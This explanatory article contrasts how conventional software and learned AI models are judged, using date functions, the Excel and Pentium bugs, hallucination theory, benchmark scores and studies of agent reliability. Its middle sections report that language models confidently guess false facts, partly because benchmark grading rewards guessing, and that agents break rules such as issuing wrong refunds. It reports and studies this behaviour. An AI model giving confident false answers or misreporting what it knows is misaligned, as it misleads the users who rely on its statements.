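# Accuracy and Correctness: Why AI Components Are Judged by Failure Rates

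## How conventional software and learned models are judged

For most of the history of computing, programmers wrote the rules a program followed, and anyone could check its results against a specification. Many products now also contain learned models, which an algorithm derives from large numbers of examples. Spam filters, speech recognisers, systems that analyse medical images and the large language models behind chatbots all work this way.

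Engineers call a hand-written program, such as a function that computes the next calendar day, correct or incorrect, and one wrong result is enough to show that it contains a mistake. For a learned model, such as a detector that looks for cancer in radiology images, they report the percentage of images it classifies correctly, and they may be satisfied with a figure like 96 percent.

### A function with a specification

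The function `next_date` takes a year, a month and a day, and returns the next day's date. Its specification, which defines the correct outputs for each permitted input, is only a few lines long. The month must be between 1 and 12 and the day between 1 and 31, the output is the next day in the Gregorian calendar, and the function must reject dates that do not exist. The calendar's rules are exact, so anyone can work out the right answer for any date without running the program. For example, every fourth year is a leap year, except century years not divisible by 400. The day after 28 February 2000 is therefore 29 February, while the day after 28 February 1900 is 1 March.

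If the programmer forgets the exception for century years, the function returns 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, as the day after 28 February 1900. The function has a defect, a flaw that makes a product depart from its specification and calls for repair. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days, and the faulty function gives the wrong next day for only three of them. No software engineer would defend the function by pointing out that it is right for 99.998 percent of dates.

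*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides the path to a wrong result into three stages. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. The missing exception in `next_date` is a fault. It stays dormant when the function handles dates in 2024, for example. A date in February 1900 activates it, and the function stores 29 instead of 28 as the length of the month, which is an error. The error does no harm for 10 February, because 11 February follows either way, but for 28 February the function returns 29 February instead of 1 March, which is a failure. If a payroll program relies on `next_date`, that failure becomes a fault inside the payroll program and can lead to an error and a failure there.

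A system can fail without crashing. A consultant writing on the ploeh blog in March 2026 described a reporting system that had double-counted one number for months before anyone noticed. Managers were using that number to plan how many people a programme could admit.

Writers use these words differently, which can confuse people who read across fields. Avižienis and colleagues treat "bug" and "defect" as everyday names for kinds of fault, and *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) still follows their scheme. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its definitions from an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, under which an error may be a human mistake and a fault is the form that mistake takes in the software. Error therefore comes before fault in the standard, but after it in the scheme of Avižienis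 and colleagues, and failure comes last in both.

### What passing tests can show

A software test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the specification requires. A reasonable set of tests for `next_date` might check that 1 February follows 31 January 2011, that 29 February follows 28 February 2020, and that 1 March follows 28 February 2021. The faulty version passes all three. Only a test with a century year such as 1900 would expose the fault, and a programmer who forgot the exception is unlikely to think of that test. Measuring how much of the code the tests execute, a common check on their quality, would not help either, because a missing rule has no code to execute.

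Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38. Passing tests therefore show that a program is right on the inputs tested and give some confidence about the rest. A mathematical proof that the program matches its specification covers every input, but the program can still be wrong if the specification is wrong.

Plenty of evidence shows that defects get past testing. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) examined the histories of mature open-source projects written in C, C++ and Java, and sorted repaired defects by whether they were found before or after release. They classified each defect by the labels and wording of its bug report and, if those left doubt, by who had filed it. They identified 7,128 defects found only after release and roughly 186,000 found earlier.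 The ratio is not a reliable escape rate, because the researchers excluded every ambiguous case. The late defects were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often.

### Known defects in finished products

All of this checking is verification, which compares a program with its specification. Validation checks whether the specification, and the program built to it, meet the user's need. If a customer wanted the next day in the Hebrew calendar, a flawless Gregorian `next_date` would pass verification but be useless to that customer. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail either because it does not comply with the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

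The century rule mistake has occurred in real software. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year, and Excel adopted the same assumption so that users could move worksheets between the two programs. Microsoft could correct the error but has chosen not to, because a correction would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day, whereas the uncorrected version gives wrong weekdays only for dates before 1 March 1900. Whether the Lotus programmers made a mistake or were deliberately saving memory is still in dispute, as PC Gamer's *Today I learned that Excel incorrectly assumes 1900 was a leap year* recounts. Excel's output is wrong regardless of the original cause or Microsoft's decision to leave it, because the Gregorian calendar has no 29 February 1900. Microsoft itself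 calls the assumption incorrect in its article's title.

A different specification can make the leap year bug correct behavior, and one does. In 2012 the bodies responsible for the international standard on spreadsheet files removed the bug from the main part of the standard but kept it for a "transitional" class of files. Under the amendment to ISO/IEC's *Office Open XML File Formats* (2012), these files "must always exhibit the leap year bug", so a program that leaves 29 February 1900 out of one departs from its specification. Correctness is therefore always relative to some specification, and people can disagree about which one should apply. Once they have chosen, a program's handling of any particular date is either correct or incorrect.

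Other software also ships with known defects, though Excel's is unusually old. Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 25H2 known issues and notifications* (2025) publicly lists problems in an operating system that the company already offers to all eligible devices. In *Won't Fix or Postponed?* (2004), a Microsoft developer explained how to sort bugs that the team would not repair in the current version, and preferred to mark as many as possible "Won't Fix". According to the chapter *Post-Release Defect Removal* in *The Economics of Software Quality*, developers remove about 85 percent of defects before delivery on average. Testers had already found some of the remaining defects, but nobody had repaired them by the release date.

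There are respectable reasons for this. In *My life as a Code Economist*, Sink (2005), the founder of a small software company, proposed four questions to ask about every bug: how bad its effect is, how often it occurs, how much work a repair would take, and what the repair might break. A repair had just caused a new bug in the company's product, Vault, which stores successive versions of programmers' files. A maintenance release on a Monday included a small repair for Mac and Linux users that stopped customers from retrieving certain files. By Friday the company had issued two more releases, the second of which withdrew the repair and so brought back the original bug.

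Sink was weighing severity against frequency, as someone would when deciding whether a cancer detector was good enough to use. Engineers even estimate failure rates for conventional systems. Since conventional software is not perfect and its makers do not always aim for perfection, it must differ from learned models in something other than the quality of the finished product.

### A function learned from examples

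The cancer detector receives a radiology image and facts such as the patient's age and medical history, and returns yes or no. In a hospital, it would advise the doctor who makes the diagnosis. "Return yes if the patient has cancer" states the goal, but it isn't a specification like the one for `next_date`, because it gives no rule for getting from an image's pixels to the right answer, and nobody knows how to write that rule in full.

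Developers instead collect thousands of example images, each labeled with whether the patient turned out to have cancer. Training starts with a function that has many adjustable numbers. An algorithm runs the function on the examples, compares its outputs with the labels, and changes the numbers slightly so that the two agree more often. After many rounds, the developers freeze the numbers. The result is a learned model, a function fitted to data. Santhanam (2020) points out in *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* that no requirements document for such a function exists at design time.

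A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise every image it was trained on and still be useless on the next patient, so agreement with the training examples proves little. Developers therefore set aside some of the labelled images as a test set before training begins, and run the trained model on them afterwards. Accuracy is the number of correct outputs divided by the total number of outputs. It describes performance on that test set, and applies to other patients only to the extent that their images resemble those in the set. It is also an average. According to DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, the usual practice of training on one data set and testing on another reveals average-case performance and can leave bad failures on particular inputs undiscovered.

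The detector can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a "yes" for a patient without cancer, and a false negative is a "no" for a patient who has it. Accuracy lumps them together. Take two imaginary detectors and a test set of 1,000 images, 100 of which come from patients with cancer:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 90 | 70 |
| Cancers missed (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
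| Healthy patients cleared | 870 | 890 |
| Healthy patients flagged (false positives) | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |

Two cancer-screening models can have the same accuracy but make different kinds of errors, and few doctors would be indifferent between them. A false positive causes worry and leads to further procedures, some of them risky. A false negative can leave a tumour to grow until treatment no longer works. Developers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, because many models produce a score and people choose the threshold above which it counts as a "yes". Lowering the threshold detects more cancers but also alarms more healthy patients.

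Developers look at how many images the detector misreads and which ones, and ask whether a hospital could work with those errors. They would not write a separate test for each patient and reject the detector for misreading one image, so none of these counts works like a failed test for `next_date`. Judging the detector this way resembles validation more than verification, though the terms are not yet settled for AI. NIST, the US standards agency, has been inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI systems.

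The words "defect" and "bug" aren't settled either. DeepMind defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification and applies the word to learned models too, which works as long as somebody can state the specification. Santhanam writes that for learned functions "there is no simple way to define a defect", and gives the example of an image recogniser that labels some cats as dogs, which the statistical nature of the method allows. Yet the same paper later lists bugs in the model itself, and gives a cat labelled as a dog as evidence of one. ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality standard for AI systems, deals with the difficulty by changing its definition of functional correctness, on the grounds that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances" (quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*).

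That describes the difference in practice but doesn't explain why one wrong date is a defect and one misread image is not. Detector A is wrong far more often, for one image in 25 compared with about one date in 49,000 for the faulty `next_date`. Its errors can also do more harm, since a missed cancer matters far more than a nonexistent day in 1900.

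## Why a learned model is judged by its failure rate

The usual explanation is that learned models lack a specification, and it has little to do with how often they are wrong. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on building products around learned models, argues that a component can only be correct or incorrect relative to a specification, and that developers use machine learning for functions nobody can specify. A function fitted to a limited number of imperfect examples will be wrong on some inputs. One wrong output therefore doesn't show a defect, and developers should ask whether the model is good enough for its use.

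This argument suits the cancer detector well. It suits many of the tasks people now give to language models rather badly.

### Specifications and right answers

Kästner compares two functions. The first, `compute_deductions`, takes a taxpayer's income and expenses and returns the deductions, and its documentation cites the part of the US tax code that contains the rules. One programmer can write the function from that description, and another can rely on it without reading the code. The second, `transcribe`, takes an audio file and returns the text spoken in it. A tester couldn't use that description to decide whether the transcript should include every "um", or how to write a mumbled name that two listeners hear differently.

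Conventional software often lacks a full specification too. Kästner concedes that comprehensive, formal specifications are rare and that engineers routinely work from vague or incomplete text. People still say that ordinary programs have bugs, because a partial specification is enough to show that an output is wrong. If `transcribe` returns three paragraphs for a silent recording, it has failed, even if people disagree about whether it should transcribe "um". Testers can turn partial rules like this into automatic checks, but they can't use them to show that a program is right on every input. Without a full specification, developers therefore can't declare a learned model correct, though they can still recognise many of its wrong outputs.

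A specification can also exist when nobody knows the right answer. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs that people write because they don't have the answer. A program that computes a digit of pi further out than anyone has before has an exact specification, but a tester has nothing to compare its output with, except perhaps the output of a second program written independently. Testers call a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones an oracle. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, presents the lack of an oracle as a problem for both software and learned models.

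The cancer detector is almost the reverse of the pi program. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up will usually settle whether a patient had cancer, so a hospital can count the detector's wrong outputs. But nobody can write a rule that gets the right answer from the detector's input, and sometimes no such rule exists, because the input is only a picture and a few facts. If one patient has a tumour and another has a harmless lump that looks identical, no function of the image can be right about both. `next_date` does not have this problem, because the year, month and day contain everything it needs.

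### Where wrong outputs come from

Suppose 100 patients have images and histories so alike that no method could tell them apart, and 20 of them have cancer. A detector that answers "no" for all of them is wrong 20 times, and one that answers "yes" is wrong 80 times. Choosing randomly between the two answers gives an average of between 20 and 80 errors. Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate, here 20 percent, the Bayes error. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't reduce it, but a second scan or a biopsy might, because it would give the detector a different input.

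Other wrong outputs come from the examples. If a radiologist recorded "no cancer" for a patient who had it, the training algorithm adjusts the function towards the mistake. There may also be too few examples. A detector can find most forms of cancer but entirely miss a rare one that hardly appears in its training data.

A model's failure rate on new inputs, which developers call its generalisation error, is usually higher than its rate on the training examples, because even a large, carefully labelled set of examples can contain patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Kästner describes models for cancer prognosis that relied on the scanner's ID number, which is embedded in each scan. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too ill to move, so scans from those machines were more likely to show cancer. The ID number improved the models' predictions on the training data, but it could cause errors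 at a hospital that used its scanners differently.

A model's form can also rule out the right answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 1980s and 1990s, when many language models predicted each word from only the two before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text its developers train it on.

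Of these causes, only ambiguous inputs make errors unavoidable for every possible function. Better data or a better model can reduce the others and sometimes remove them. For example, someone could train a model on all 146,097 dates in the Gregorian cycle until it got every one right, and the learned `next_date` would be as correct as a hand-written one. Learned models are sometimes wrong on the tasks people use them for, but this is a well-supported generalisation rather than a theorem about learning.

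### When a model is good enough

If no detector could have separated those 100 patients, misreading one of them is not evidence that anything needs repair. That conclusion is much weaker when the mistake comes from the data or the model. According to Kästner, mistakes usually follow from what the model has learned rather than occurring evenly at random. One missed case of a rare cancer may be the first sign that the detector misses all of them. So a single wrong output is worth investigating, even though there is good reason not to reject the model over it.

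Kästner recommends that developers ask whether a model works well enough, either on average on test data or within a particular system. The statistician George Box made a similar point when he said that all models are wrong but some are useful. Usefulness depends on who uses the output. Kästner's book follows an imaginary company that sells automatic transcripts to academics. A researcher who can replay an interview may not mind a few wrong words per page, but one customer complains that the service got medical diagnoses wrong with high confidence. Likewise, people may forgive a voice assistant that mishears "Add asafetida to my shopping list" but not one that mishears "Call mom".

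The quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 uses much the same reasoning. It keeps the conventional definition of functional correctness, which already treats correctness as a matter of degree, and adds only a note about AI systems. Clause 5.4 of the 2023 edition treats these systems differently, particularly those that use probabilistic machine learning, because "a certain error rate is expected in their outputs". According to the clause, people must therefore measure correctness and incorrectness carefully, and it refers them to a separate document for methods.

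The clause sets no limit on the error rate. "Expected" is a forecast, so a supplier who quotes the clause has not shown that any particular rate is acceptable. The clause is also broader than Kästner's argument because it covers a type of technology rather than a type of task. It applies to a language model that adds two numbers as well as to the cancer detector.

The planned second edition seems unlikely to change this. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the European version of the draft, keeps the note about AI systems unchanged and still lists functional correctness among the characteristics modified for AI. The main changes include a new quality model for AI services and a new characteristic for environmental sustainability. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026, and ISO/IEC still lists the edition as under development.

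### Tasks that do have a specification

Many requests to language models have answers that anyone can check. A sum has one right answer. A court case that a lawyer wants to cite either exists or doesn't, and Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases. If a programmer asks a model to fix code, tests can show whether the fixed code does what they require, although code that passes may still contain other mistakes. A conventional program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language.

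Kästner writes that people use machine learning because they don't know how to "specify and implement" certain functions. Specifying and implementing are separate difficulties. A proof checker's rules specify exactly what counts as a proof, but nobody knows how to write by hand a program that finds a proof of any given theorem. A learned model can often find one, and when it doesn't, its output is wrong under those rules, just as 29 February 1900 is wrong under the rules of the calendar.

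Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten independent trials the model answered two or three, but the correct answer is one. It probably failed because language models receive text in chunks called tokens, here something like D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out intermediate steps, went through the word letter by letter and counted one D. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the wrong answers to a model poorly suited to the task.

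It would be odd to defend the answer "two Ds" as part of an expected error rate, because the task has an exact rule, the model broke it ten times out of ten, and a better model was available. Developers may still report a failure rate for letter counting or arithmetic, because there are too many possible questions to test them all and the model may get only some of them wrong. The rate then describes how often the model breaks a known rule, and the people running the system can use the same rule to check an output before anyone relies on it.

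### Models that may decline to answer

All the functions discussed so far had to give an answer. A language model can also output "I don't know", which makes it harder to argue that wrong outputs are unavoidable.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a huge collection of text, producing a base model. Post-training then adjusts it to answer questions and follow instructions. People commonly call a language model's plausible but false statements hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a base model produces false statements, even if every statement in its training text is true.

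Their proof compares producing statements with a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Take a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random picks from E. The base model can serve as a classifier for this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and as false otherwise. Then

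error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the base model produces a false statement. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text.

The model gives each false statement the classifier accepts a probability of more than 1/|E|, so each one adds at least that much to the error rate. If the classifier rejects valid statements that make up, for example, 10 percent of the text, a well-calibrated model also puts about 10 percent of its probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can take up at most |V|/|E| of that, and false statements get the rest. Adding the two contributions gives the limit. The limit has a factor of 2 because each half of the test counts for only half of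 the misclassification rate.

The limit matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, while another person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample is missing. Kalai and colleagues apply it to training text. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear there only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong.

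That figure leaves out several corrections that the full theorem subtracts, one of which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. If 20 percent of the examples appear once, the guaranteed minimum is about 8 percent for a million examples and about 19 percent for a billion, minus δ in both cases. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proved an earlier version that didn't include questions or the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier result gives no information once the training text is too large relative to the number of statements missing from it, unless one adds an assumption about their probabilities.

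A finished product can still avoid hallucination. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything is never wrong, and neither is a system that has a database of checked answers and a calculator and declines every other question. Neither produces text with the frequencies of the training text, so both have a large δ and the limit doesn't usefully apply to them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and post-training can move a model away from that state.

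Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of the way people grade language models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded answers this way. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains, a model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that declines is sure to get none. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests reward it for guessing.

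The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with a 95 percent chance of being right then gains 0.5 points on average by answering (0.95 − 0.05 × 9), and one with an 80 percent chance loses a point on average. With no threshold, the penalty is zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. The mathematics is sound, but how much of the hallucination in current models comes from grading is a separate, empirical question.

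Recent measurements show that models vary widely in their tendency to guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, two newer OpenAI models.

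A rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of a model's answers are wrong, because the calculation leaves out every question the model got right. For three of the models, the firm's other scores allow an estimate of what happened across the whole test:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% |
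| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |

On accuracy alone, Opus comes first and Argon last. The firm's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which puts Carbon first with 54, followed by Opus with 48 and Argon with 46. With nine points off for each wrong answer, Argon would lead with about 29, Carbon would have 16 and Opus would fall to around −91. That last comparison is a little unfair, because the models' instructions didn't mention such a penalty, and the models might have declined to answer more often if they had. But someone who needs a reliable fact could reasonably choose a different model from someone who wants a useful first guess.

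Developers can also reduce guessing without giving up right answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had dropped from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But readers can't tell from these figures why a model gave a particular wrong answer. The firm describes the rate as a tendency to guess, but some wrong answers may repeat false statements that were common in the training text.

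### Which tasks the argument fits

Kästner's argument is strongest for reading scans. Nobody can write down the rule for reading them, some scans don't contain the answer, and a detector that declined every uncertain case would leave many scans to the doctor. The argument also holds for most speech recognition, although many wrong transcripts are obvious to anyone who hears the recording.

Records establish the right answer for birthdays and similar facts, so the correct output is well specified. But the training text may not contain the fact, in which case the model can give either a wrong answer or no answer. Developers influence which it does through post-training, so a high rate of wrong answers partly reflects their decisions.

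Arithmetic, letter counting and formal proofs have exact rules, so a missing specification cannot explain a wrong output there. Code with tests is a mixed case, since the tests define part of what the program should do and the programmer has to judge the rest. People still quote failure rates for all these tasks because a language model can be given far more questions than anyone could check in advance.

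## What a failure probability describes

Three properties of a software component can vary separately: whether it gives the same output each time it gets the same input, whether its outputs are correct, and whether a specification determines what counts as correct. People often conflate these properties when they contrast ordinary software with AI by calling the first deterministic and the second probabilistic. A quoted failure rate also suggests that a model fails by chance, as a die sometimes lands on six.

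| Component | Same output for the same input? | Outputs correct? | Specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `next_date` without the century rule | Yes | For all but three dates in 400 years | Yes |
| A function that shuffles a pack of cards | No | Always | Yes |
| Cancer detector A, after training | Yes | For 96% of test images | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK | No | Never, in ten trials | Yes |

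A card-shuffling function uses chance but is never wrong, because its specification allows every order. The cancer detector uses no chance once its developers have fixed its parameters, so if it misreads a scan today, it will misread the same scan tomorrow. The chance in its 4 percent failure rate comes from the patients, since nobody knows whose scan will arrive next.

### How a deterministic program gets a failure rate

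Ordinary programs have failure rates for the same reason. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) explains how to work out a system's operational profile, a quantitative description of how people will use it. The encyclopedia article *Software Reliability Theory* defines the profile as the set of operations a program can execute and the probability of each. Musa wanted developers to divide their effort among a program's functions according to use. The profile also determines how often a given defect leads to a failure.

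The failure rate of the faulty `next_date` depends on which dates it is given, even though the code and the defect stay the same. A payroll program that only calls it on dates from 2024 onwards will get right answers until 28 February 2100, so the failure rate until then is zero. A program that picks dates evenly from the whole 400-year cycle will get a wrong answer about once in 49,000 uses. An archive that catalogues the newspapers of 1900 day by day will get one wrong answer in 365 uses.

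Intel's early Pentium processors had a well-known defect with a tiny failure rate. The chip divided by looking up values in a built-in table, and in early Pentiums five entries were missing. Few divisions needed those entries, but 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 did, and every affected chip gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 every time. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician who was computing with prime numbers, reported the problem in October 1994.

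Intel estimated that a division of two random numbers would go wrong about once in nine billion times, and that an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated that the user would meet it once every 24 days. These last two estimates concern the same five missing entries but differ by a factor of about 400,000 because the companies assumed different operational profiles. IBM assumed that people divide far more often, and that the numbers in real spreadsheets hit the missing entries more often than random numbers do.

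In December 1994 Intel offered a free replacement to any owner who wanted one, and took a $475 million charge to cover the cost. In its own analysis, Intel called the problem a flaw while putting the error rate at one in nine billion. A low error rate may be a good reason to leave a defect alone, but it has no bearing on whether the chip divides correctly.

### Adding up the inputs a model gets wrong

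The same reasoning gives a definition that covers learned models. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, needed one in order to set accuracy requirements for a model that detects signs as part of an aircraft's emergency braking system. After training, such a model is a fixed function f. For each input x, let 1_f(x) be 1 if the model's output is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let Pr(x) be the probability that x arises in use. Then

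failure probability = Σ 1_f(x) × Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs. In words, it is the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong. For the archive of 1900, the sum has a single term that isn't zero, 1/365.

The formula applies whether or not a model uses learning or behaves randomly, but it requires a profile. Suppose a detector misreads 2 percent of scans from fixed machines and 10 percent of scans from mobile ones. Its failure probability is 2.8 percent at a hospital where 10 percent of scans come from mobile machines, and 6.8 percent at one where 60 percent do.

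Pai also proves that, for a model that answers yes or no, this quantity equals the generalisation error if every wrong answer counts as one and every right answer as zero. Machine learning developers and safety engineers therefore estimate the same number under different names, as long as each kind of image is as common in the developers' tests as it is in use.

The formula needs adjusting if the same input can have different right answers, or if the model can give different outputs for the same input. The first is true of the 100 patients with indistinguishable scans, 20 of whom have cancer. The sum then has to run over pairs of scan and diagnosis, and a detector that answers "no" is wrong for a fifth of those patients. The second is usually true of language models. The 1 or 0 for each input then becomes the probability that the model gets that input wrong.

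### What varies in a language model

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software that runs it then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how much sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always produce the same text.

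Even at temperature zero, a language model often doesn't give the same output when a prompt is repeated. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

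The cause is rounding, because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits. With only three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 would come out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of additions can therefore change a total. On a real computer, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives zero, because the 0.1 is rounded away, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

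Repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives identical results down to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejected many engineers' explanation that the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations causes the variation in ordinary use of a language model. The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a separate trial with a smaller model.

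A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75 percent to 43.91 percent in one run, while "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent in another. A model that reasons at length may then follow a different line of argument for thousands of tokens. The study ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of graphics chips (GPUs) and in batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation across the set-ups of about 9 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers.

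That competition has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. Larger swings may occur elsewhere. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making language models deterministic, cites repeated runs at temperature zero whose accuracy differed by double-digit percentages.

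Engineers are still removing these differences. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of additions in the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic, and got identical bits from three generations of Nvidia chips in all seven test cases. They also found that some apparent differences between chips came from the prompts. One model's standard template inserts the current date into every prompt, so test runs on different days sent the model different inputs. This alone made up to 37.6 percent of prompts appear to give different results on different chips.

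None of this work makes a model more accurate. In the Feynman experiment, the texts were identical up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations were correct. DeepSeek-V3's count of the Ds in its own name varied between two and three, both wrong, so removing the variation would only have made it repeat one wrong answer. Repeatable output still has some value, since a programmer can reproduce a failure to investigate it, and an auditor can replay exactly what a customer saw.

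### Two agents at 90 percent

Repeatability matters a great deal in practice when a language model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. Suppose two agents each complete 90 percent of their tasks. One always fails the same tenth of tasks and always completes the rest. The other can do every task but has a 10 percent chance of failing on each attempt, independent of earlier attempts.

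*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a score for outcome consistency. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs when the agent repeats the task several times. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

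| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, on average | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Chance of completing a typical task eight times running | 100% | 43% |
| Tasks completed at least once in eight attempts | 90% | Almost 100% |

The 43 percent is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times. For the steady agent, a "typical" task is one of the nine in ten that it can do, and its chance of completing the others is zero. No agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks can score below 0.64, so these two are the extremes.

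Rabanser and colleagues prefer steady failures, because a company can find the tasks that go wrong and repair the agent or give those tasks to a person. They describe an airline's agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five, which is unfair to the customers it turns down. But the erratic agent has an advantage when failures are obvious and harmless, because a customer can try again and may succeed. Retrying doesn't help with a task that the steady agent always fails. If a failure is irreversible, such as deleting the wrong file, a second attempt doesn't help with either agent.

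Real agents fall between these extremes. The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used two established tests, GAIA and τ-bench. They chose a subset of 165 GAIA questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats. Agents also rated their own confidence, and another language model checked for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

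From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** covers how much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and rewording.
- **Predictability** covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures, with a third metric that combines the two.
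- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm the violations could do.

Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, while the overall reliability score, which excludes safety, improved only slightly. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which questions they would fail.

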